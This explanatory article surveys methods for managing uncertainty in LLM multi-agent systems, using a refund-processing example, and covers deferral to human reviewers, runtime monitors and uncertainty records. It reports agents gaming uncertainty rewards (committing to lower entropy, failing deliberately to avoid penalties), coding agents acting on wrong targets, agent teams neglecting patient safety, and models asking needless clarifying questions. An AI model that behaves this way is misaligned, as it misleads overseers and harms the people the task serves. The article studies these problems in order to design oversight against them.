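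*CONTRA* (2026) reports that this method often misses necessary questions. In a test with at most five questions per task, CONTRA's method had a higher F1 score with all four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Agents that don't ask may do damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave five set-ups of widely used coding agents unclear instructions for running servers and software. When agents acted on the wrong target, it was mainly because the instructions left the target unclear. Hints about how much damage an action could do made little difference.

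### The limits of human review

Sending every doubtful case to a person can be less safe than sending only some, because reviewers get tired. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, to a minimum of 20%. The system had to screen 125 actions by coding agents, many of them hard to judge. When it sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent every action.

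This result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, and no real reviewers took part. Still, it shows why the cost and benefit of asking vary. If a tired reviewer cuts the 30% risk only to 20%, asking at a cost of 10 no longer brings a net gain.

Better deferral rules can account for changes in an expert's accuracy and workload. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* bases each decision on the expert's record of right and wrong answers, so the system hands over fewer cases when that expert's accuracy falls. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the threshold depends on how many cases are already waiting, and once the queue is full the system has to accept the model's answer. For payments, it would be safer to let the customer wait.

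A company can also check whether its reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, concludes that effective oversight requires people to understand the system, see what it does, have real control over it and intervene in time. A reviewer who sees only "Approve €200?", without the source of the price, meets few of these requirements.

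Replacing the reviewer with another model may not reduce interruptions. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), three models acting as teachers, including GPT-5.2, stepped in during more than 90% of trials. People stepped in later.

### Signals that agents ignore or learn to game

A model may have a useful signal of its own uncertainty and still not act on it. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which robotic agents carried on despite uncertainty about what they saw or could physically do. By contrast, the models in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked for clarification on 82% to 93% of requests that were already clear. In four model families, the internal activations correctly represented what the user meant, but changing that representation did not change whether the model asked.

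Better calibration can't fix this, because the decision doesn't depend on the confidence signal. One remedy is to take the decision away from the model, as KnowNo does with its conformal threshold. The refund system could likewise use ordinary code to hold any payment whose confidence score is too low, whatever the agent decides.

Developers can also try training the model to use the signal. Lin and colleagues describe methods that add an uncertainty term to the reward at each step, either to encourage exploration or to penalize confident errors. An agent can game this term, as it can game rewards for sounding sure. For example, if training penalizes entropy, the agent can lower its entropy by committing to one answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

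It helps to tie an agent's reward to the outcome. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time and receives a penalty equal to the Brier score of its stated confidence. Its average penalty is 0.21 if it states 0.70 and 0.29 if it states 0.99, so exaggerating its confidence increases the penalty. But the agent could avoid the penalty by always failing and stating a confidence of 0. Adding a reward of 1 for each success removes this incentive to fail. If the agent succeeds with probability p and states p, its expected reward after the penalty is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with its success rate.

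Decisions to stop need a different reward, because an agent that loses points only for failures will learn to stop too often. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Pan and others that rewards stopping when the run would have failed and penalizes it when the run would have succeeded, so an agent can't earn the reward just by reporting more doubt.

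## Managing uncertainty from design through operation

Rules for when agents should ask, stop or hand over only work if somebody has decided beforehand which agents may act, what a mistake costs and who can put a payment on hold. The rules also have to stay valid when the company changes a model or a price list. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) assigns people a role at each of four stages. During design, regulators turn ethical principles into technical specifications and set the limits of acceptable behavior. During development, experts build in uncertainty measures and safety guarantees. At deployment, evaluators check the system in real use, and during maintenance, monitors watch for new patterns and adapt the system.

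They also reviewed ten kinds of application, from software development to financial trading, and found that seven did not handle uncertainty and the other three handled it only partially.

### Risk and roles at the design stage

The refund company can start from the payment, the only step it cannot reverse. Suppose it tolerates wrong payments in 2% of cases. By the union bound, it stays within this limit if the error rates of the individual steps add up to no more than 2%. It could allow 1% for the price and 1% for the policy check. This leaves no room for errors in the arithmetic, so the company can use ordinary code for that step.

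The searcher finds the wrong price 10% of the time, so the design fails before anyone has built it. A second lookup in the payment records that corrects nine in ten wrong prices would reduce the error rate to 1%.

To make the team diverse, the company should vary the agents' sources before varying their models, and measure how often the agents fail together. An agent that checks the price should do so before it reads the searcher's message, because otherwise its agreement may be false consensus. The rule for combining answers depends on the field. Hu and colleagues point out in their earlier position paper that a majority vote may be fine for recommending content but fails in healthcare, where a minority of experts may hold the critical opinion. If four agents report €480 from the public page and one reports €360 from the payment records, the company should believe the agent that used the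 payment records.

### Who is responsible for the result

Dividing the work can leave nobody responsible for the outcome. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They received 400 patient records. Their two goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, each of whom built one part of the program.

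With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. To find out why, the study used another model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than single agents.

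Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. In the first one in the table, the manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. The table shows how much larger a share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team did, in percentage points across models. The last column compares only runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing.

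| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain among runs with similar checking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Both | 31.8 | 12.0 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 3.9 |

Most of the safety lead's benefit disappears in the last column, which suggests that the benefit came from more checking. The document's benefit hardly changes. The document seems to have made each coder more cautious without making anyone test the whole program.

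Agents reviewing one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. This is a concern for the refund chain, where a reviewer is the only safeguard. The company could instead make one agent responsible for ensuring that the customer gets the right amount, and give it access to the payment records and the power to hold the payment.

The evidence for this explanation has limits. All five models came from one company. The model that labeled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, differences in checking consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The score also counts only missed cases. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect score, so a low score partly reflects a different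 choice between safety and cost.

### Building and testing

Next, the company has to choose an uncertainty score. Lin and colleagues advise developers to consider their access to the model, the computation available per step, what the score will trigger, and whether they have labeled runs from their own tasks. Drawing ten samples at each of 20 steps, for example, takes 200 generations. Good calibration matters more when the score is used to release payments than when it only adds a note to a log, where errors do little harm.

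The payment records show the right amounts for past refunds, so the company can label whole runs with little effort. It can also estimate the chance of success partway through a run by finishing the run many times from that point. Lin and colleagues describe Math-Shepherd, which labels steps in mathematical reasoning this way. If the refund team restarts 20 times from "Price: €480" in a test copy of the system and 12 runs end with the right payment, the label for that point is 0.60. These labels apply only to the agents that finished the runs.

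The HotpotQA tests showed that as few as 25 labeled runs can improve calibration, but the company needs far more before it can let the team pay without review. If it audits 25 payments above its chosen threshold and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence takes 299 payments without an error, and these must not include the cases the company used to pick the threshold. The company should also check calibration at every hand-off, not only over the whole run.

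### Training agents to express doubt

Developers can train a model to say when it doesn't know. Lin and colleagues describe R-tuning, a 2024 method that first lets the model answer a set of questions with known answers. It puts the questions the model got right in one group and the rest in another. Training then maximizes

Σ log p(y + "sure" | x) + Σ log p(y + "unsure" | x)

where x is the question and y is the correct answer. The first sum covers the questions the model got right and the second covers the others. If the analyst answers 800 of 1,000 policy questions correctly, it learns to add "sure" to those 800 answers and "unsure" to the other 200. The labels describe what this model knew at that moment, so a newer model needs its own.

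Another method changes the reward. Developers often train a model against a second model that predicts how much people will like an answer. These predictions can be far too high for unfamiliar answers, and training will drive the model towards exactly those answers. A cautious reward subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty:

r = μ − βσ

Here μ is the predicted reward, σ is its uncertainty and β sets how cautious the training is. With β = 1, an answer with a predicted reward of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.4 scores 0.5, while a more familiar answer with a predicted reward of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.7. This discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward, but doesn't by itself teach it to report its own uncertainty.

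### Logging and monitoring

Once the team handles real refunds, a monitor can check only what is in the log. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded attacks on agents and checked them against formal rules about sequences of actions. The value of these checks depended as much on what the log contained as on what the rule language could express. For example, the company can enforce the rule "the price must come from the payment records" only if the log includes the source of every price.

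*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes a checker that takes many rules written as yes/no questions and gives a separate verdict of yes, no or not applicable on each. The refund company could see from these verdicts which rule the team broke, which it couldn't see from a single overall score. But each rule must be a question that can be answered from the log, unlike "Is the customer telling the truth?"

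### A record for every uncertainty

Logs and verdicts don't show what happened to a doubt after an agent raised it. In *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, Zhang, Yue and He (2026) propose giving every uncertainty its own record and tracking it until somebody resolves or accepts it. Their example is a multi-agent system that interprets echocardiograms (ultrasound images of the heart).

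They divide uncertainty into two groups, epistemological and ontological. Epistemological uncertainty is their term for epistemic uncertainty. Ontological uncertainty comes from the world or the system itself, and aleatoric uncertainty, which they call aleatory, is one of its three classes.

| Group | Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemological | Model | Whether the system's structure, behavior, settings and concepts suit the case | A model trained on adult scans reads a child's scan from a handheld device |
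| Epistemological | Data | Noise, missing values, unrepresentative samples and changes in the data | A scan lacks a blood-flow measurement |
| Epistemological | Inferential | Doubt about a conclusion, or about its confidence score | An adult-trained model reports 95% confidence about a child |
| Epistemological | Interpretational | Unclear wording, poor explanations and readers who draw different conclusions | "Increased chamber size" means different things at different ages |
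| Ontological | Aleatory | Physical or computational randomness | Noise in the ultrasound signal |
| Ontological | Architectural morphing | Changes to the system's structure while it runs | The system switches from an adult model to a child model |
| Ontological | Interaction | People and agents that react to one another | A cardiologist and the agents influence each other's conclusions |

The groups affect each other. Ontological uncertainty limits how much additional evidence can help, and it can turn into epistemological uncertainty over time. For example, nobody can know today how a patient's heart will beat tomorrow. By the day after, the heartbeat is a fact, but somebody may have recorded it badly.

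The record for an uncertainty u at time t is

u(t) = ⟨type, scope, O(t), P(t), E(t), c(t), R(t), τ, U↑(t), U↓(t)⟩

The type is the uncertainty's class, and the scope lists the decisions or components it affects. O is any related ontological uncertainty, P is where the information came from and whether it is still valid, E is the evidence, c is the confidence and R is the risk. The time limit τ is how long the record holds. U↑ lists the upstream uncertainties this one depends on, and U↓ lists the downstream ones it affects. In the refund team, doubt about the price would lead to doubt about the amount, which would lead to doubt about the approval. If someone later confirms the price, the system can follow the links and update the rest.

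Six kinds of agent maintain these records in a shared registry. The Observer watches the data and the state of the system, and the Reasoner interprets the Observer's findings. The Constructor creates the record and the Evolver updates it. The Orchestrator decides how to respond, such as by requiring another check or calling a person, and the Commander carries out the decision. People can clarify meanings, weigh competing explanations, accept a remaining risk or provide oversight. When the system calls on people, it must show them the open uncertainties, the evidence on both sides and the likely consequences.

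### One missing measurement

Suppose a newborn's scan lacks a Doppler measurement, which shows the speed and direction of blood flow. The system's tentative diagnosis, with a confidence of 0.72, is a patent ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that should have closed after birth. Zhang, Yue and He use both the missing measurement and the 0.72 as examples. In their framework, the case could pass through the six states as follows.

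| State | Meaning | The missing measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | Something is incomplete, unstable, conflicting or ambiguous | The Observer's completeness check finds no Doppler measurement |
| Characterized | The record has a type, scope, severity, evidence and risk | The Constructor records missing data and links it to the doubt about the diagnosis |
| Mitigated | The system is working to reduce or limit the uncertainty | The team looks for an earlier scan and asks for a new one |
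| Resolved | The evidence has reduced the risk enough for normal operation | A new scan supplies the measurement and settles the diagnosis |
| Escalated | The risk is still too high for the system to handle alone | The baby can't have a new scan soon, so the Orchestrator calls a cardiologist |
| Expired | Somebody decides despite the remaining uncertainty | The cardiologist starts treatment, and the record stays attached to that decision |

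Resolved, escalated and expired are alternative outcomes of mitigation, so a case need not pass through all three. An escalated case can also return to mitigation, for example if the cardiologist finds an older measurement.

The state name "Mitigated" is confusing because it describes work that is still going on. "Expired" is more confusing, since it means that somebody has accepted a risk. Zhang, Yue and He also let time limits trigger changes of state, but they don't explain how to distinguish an accepted risk from one whose time limit ran out. A hospital investigating a wrong treatment would need to know which had happened.

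### The standard behind the record

Zhang, Yue and He want to write these records in a standard format, *Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling (PSUM)* (2024), which defines a vocabulary for describing uncertainty. It was published by the Object Management Group, a software industry standards consortium. According to *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026), PSUM is the first standard of its kind in model-based systems engineering, where engineers design systems using linked formal models.

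PSUM attaches each uncertainty to a statement that a person, institution or machine believes. In the refund case, the searcher believes the statement "This customer paid €480". The uncertainty is about the price she paid, and its source is missing information, which PSUM distinguishes from insufficient precision and from randomness. The record can include the public page as evidence, 0.60 as the degree of belief, and a history of changes to that number. It can also include an effect, which may be another uncertainty, such as doubt about the amount of the refund.

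PSUM forbids any belief from resting on itself, even through a chain of other beliefs, which is particularly useful for teams of agents. Suppose the analyst trusts a figure of €480 because the reviewer approved it, and the reviewer approved it because the analyst had used it. Software could detect this circle and expose one form of false consensus, if the agents correctly report what their beliefs rest on.

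PSUM is harder to apply to material that language models present as evidence. OMG defines evidence as either a formal inference or a record or observation of something that happened, and explicitly excludes invented evidence. Language models sometimes invent sources, so a team would have to verify each source before recording it.

### What the framework leaves open

Zhang, Yue and He refer to improved reliability and diagnosability in their abstract, but their paper contains no measured comparison with a system that lacks the framework, and it leaves implementation to future work. The case for the framework therefore rests on its logic and examples.

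The links between records are the strongest part of that case, because they would keep the searcher's doubt about the price visible to the reviewer even if the analyst left it out of its message. But the paper gives no method for calculating confidence or risk, or for combining a record's confidence with the confidence of upstream records. It leaves the thresholds to each organization's policy. The approach also requires agents to report calibrated confidence, which many of the models in earlier sections could not do.

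Undetected doubts also cannot be recorded. The framework includes comparisons between sources, but a designer still has to know to compare the price page with the payment records.

### A moderator with explicit rules

Hu and colleagues' earlier paper describes a moderator with a similar job to the Orchestrator's. It would combine symbolic rules, which code can evaluate directly, with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system satisfies a specification. A language model would help the moderator adapt to unusual situations, and people would take part in oversight. If the agents' results conflicted, the moderator would start a recovery procedure to restore agreement. Hu and colleagues prefer this design to a language-model judge, which offers no formal guarantee. In their later paper, AI moderators handle routine operation, while human moderators handle ethical dilemmas and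 exceptional cases.

This goes further than the framework of Zhang, Yue and He, which records uncertainties but proves nothing about them. Hu and colleagues did not build the moderator. They concede that fully verifying a system of interacting agents is impractical, and suggest checking a few critical steps of the agents' reasoning instead.

In *FormalJudge* (2026), a language model extracts facts from an agent's behavior and a formal program checks whether those facts satisfy the rules. Across three benchmarks and seven agent models, this method improved on language-model judges by 16.6% on average. Persuasive wording can't affect the formal check, but the facts still come from a language model. If that model extracts the wrong purchase price, the program can approve the wrong refund even though its logic is valid.

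*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) turns clauses of a written policy into monitors for agents that support military staff. The monitors check sequences of events, because each action in a harmful sequence may look harmless by itself. A similar monitor for refunds could forbid any payment that doesn't follow a lookup in the payment records.

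### Tracing a failure to its stage

When a payment goes wrong, a Bayesian network can help the company find which agent to fix. The network is a graph in which each node has a probability that depends on the nodes leading into it, and new evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others. Suppose the price is wrong 10% of the time and the sum 1% of the time, independently, and either error makes the payment wrong. Then 10.9% of payments are wrong. Once a payment is known to be wrong, the probability that the price was wrong rises to 0.10 / 0.109, or 92%, and the probability that the sum was wrong rises to 9%. These add up to slightly more than 100% because both can be wrong at once.

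In *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026) built such a network for a system that answers questions using Wikipedia. A planner decides what to look up, an evaluator judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and a generator writes the answer. The scores for the planner and the evaluator measure how far repeated outputs differ from the one the system used, and the generator's score is P(True). The network counts a run as failed if any stage fails. Donaldson and colleagues tested it on 200 questions from each of two datasets, using two small or old models.

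| Dataset and model | Planner AUROC | Generator AUROC | Network AUROC | Network ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.1% | 69.9% | 71.6% | 0.138 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 nano | 59.2% | 71.5% | 72.4% | 0.112 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.4% | 58.8% | 55.9% | 0.481 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1 nano | 47.0% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 0.494 |

On HotpotQA, the network ranked answers only one or two points better than the generator's score alone, which could be chance with 200 questions. On StrategyQA it did worse, because it gave the planner's misleading signal as much weight as the others. Its calibration looks much better on HotpotQA, but the models also made more mistakes there, and a network that predicts failure whenever any stage looks doubtful will fit a hard dataset better. Donaldson and colleagues suggest learning from data how much weight to give each stage's signal. They don't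 report how often the network identified the faulty stage, so its ability to find faults is unproven.

*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) shows that such a network can miss bad inputs completely. The study monitored four agents that build models of insurance risk. The network combined the agents' certainty, taken from token probabilities, into one figure for the whole workflow. In one example, most steps had a certainty of about 80%, but the workflow as a whole had 55%. Custers and Aslansefat then gave the agents 20 datasets with deliberate errors.

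| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs on the original data | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Workflow certainty, original data | 73% | 55% | 60% |
| Workflow certainty, data with errors | 73% | 56% | 58% |
| Errors detected by the agents | 45% | 65% | 90% |

The models' certainty barely changed when the data were faulty, so a certainty threshold would have given almost no warning. Llama 2 was the most certain and detected the fewest errors. The agents' explicit checks were much more useful, at least with Qwen.

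Finding the faulty stage is only part of the repair. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures by mechanism, stage and missing ability. A grid of stages and abilities would separate a searcher that chose the wrong tool from one that misread the right page. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) uses this kind of diagnosis to guide corrections, and stresses that a repair must keep the rest of the workflow consistent. For example, if the company changes the searcher's output from a yearly price to a monthly one, it has to change the analyst's formula too.

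### After a change of model, tool or data

The insurance figures also show why a company can't keep its thresholds when it changes a model. If it had required a workflow certainty of 65%, an average run would have passed with Llama 2 but failed with Llama 3.1, although Llama 3.1 succeeded slightly more often and detected more errors. Changing a model's settings can also make a threshold unsuitable. When Custers and Aslansefat reduced the randomness of all the agents' outputs from the default to a low level, the certainty rose from 59% to 87%. More predictable wording can produce such a rise without making the answers more accurate.

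Sometimes the repair requires changing only one constant. Suppose the curve that turned UMAS scores into probabilities gave a refund with a score of 13.0 a 75% chance of being right. A new model writes shorter messages, which lowers every score by 10, so the old curve now gives the same refund a 98% chance. Lowering the constant b in the curve from 5 to 2 brings it back to 75%. This works only because every score moved by the same amount. If the new model is confident about different refunds, including wrong ones, no such adjustment will restore the ranking, and the company needs a different score.

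Testing the new model by itself is not enough either. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, the gap between single agents and teams was about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 59 for Mythos Preview. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team can therefore get worse when its model improves, and results on one task don't predict those on another.

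Smaller models trained to imitate larger ones need particular care because, as Lin and colleagues point out, they may not inherit the larger models' calibration. A smaller model's mistakes, though small, add up over a run and lead it into situations the larger model never encountered, where nobody has tested its confidence.

Changes in tools and data can be harder to notice. Zhang, Yue and He give the example of a hospital that buys a new ultrasound device whose readings are slightly higher on average. The agents' thresholds no longer fit, so the system flags healthy patients as abnormal. The refund team could have a similar problem if a price page starts to include tax. The company may not choose when a change happens, because vendors update models on their own schedule.

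| Change | What may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Confidence scale, shared errors, behavior in a team | The whole team on labeled refunds |
| New prompt | Scores that depend on wording or length | The curve from scores to probabilities |
| New tool or price source | The searcher's error rate | A sample of prices against payment records |
| New product or type of customer | Conformal sets and other guarantees based on past cases | Labeled refunds of the new kind |

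The company could keep a fixed set of past refunds with known amounts and run the team on it every day in a test copy of the system. This would reveal many changes by vendors. The company also needs to audit random current payments, since old refunds don't test how the team handles a new product. After any larger change, the new team could work alongside the old one, without access to payments until enough of its results have passed an audit. The €50 limit on payments without approval can stay in force throughout.
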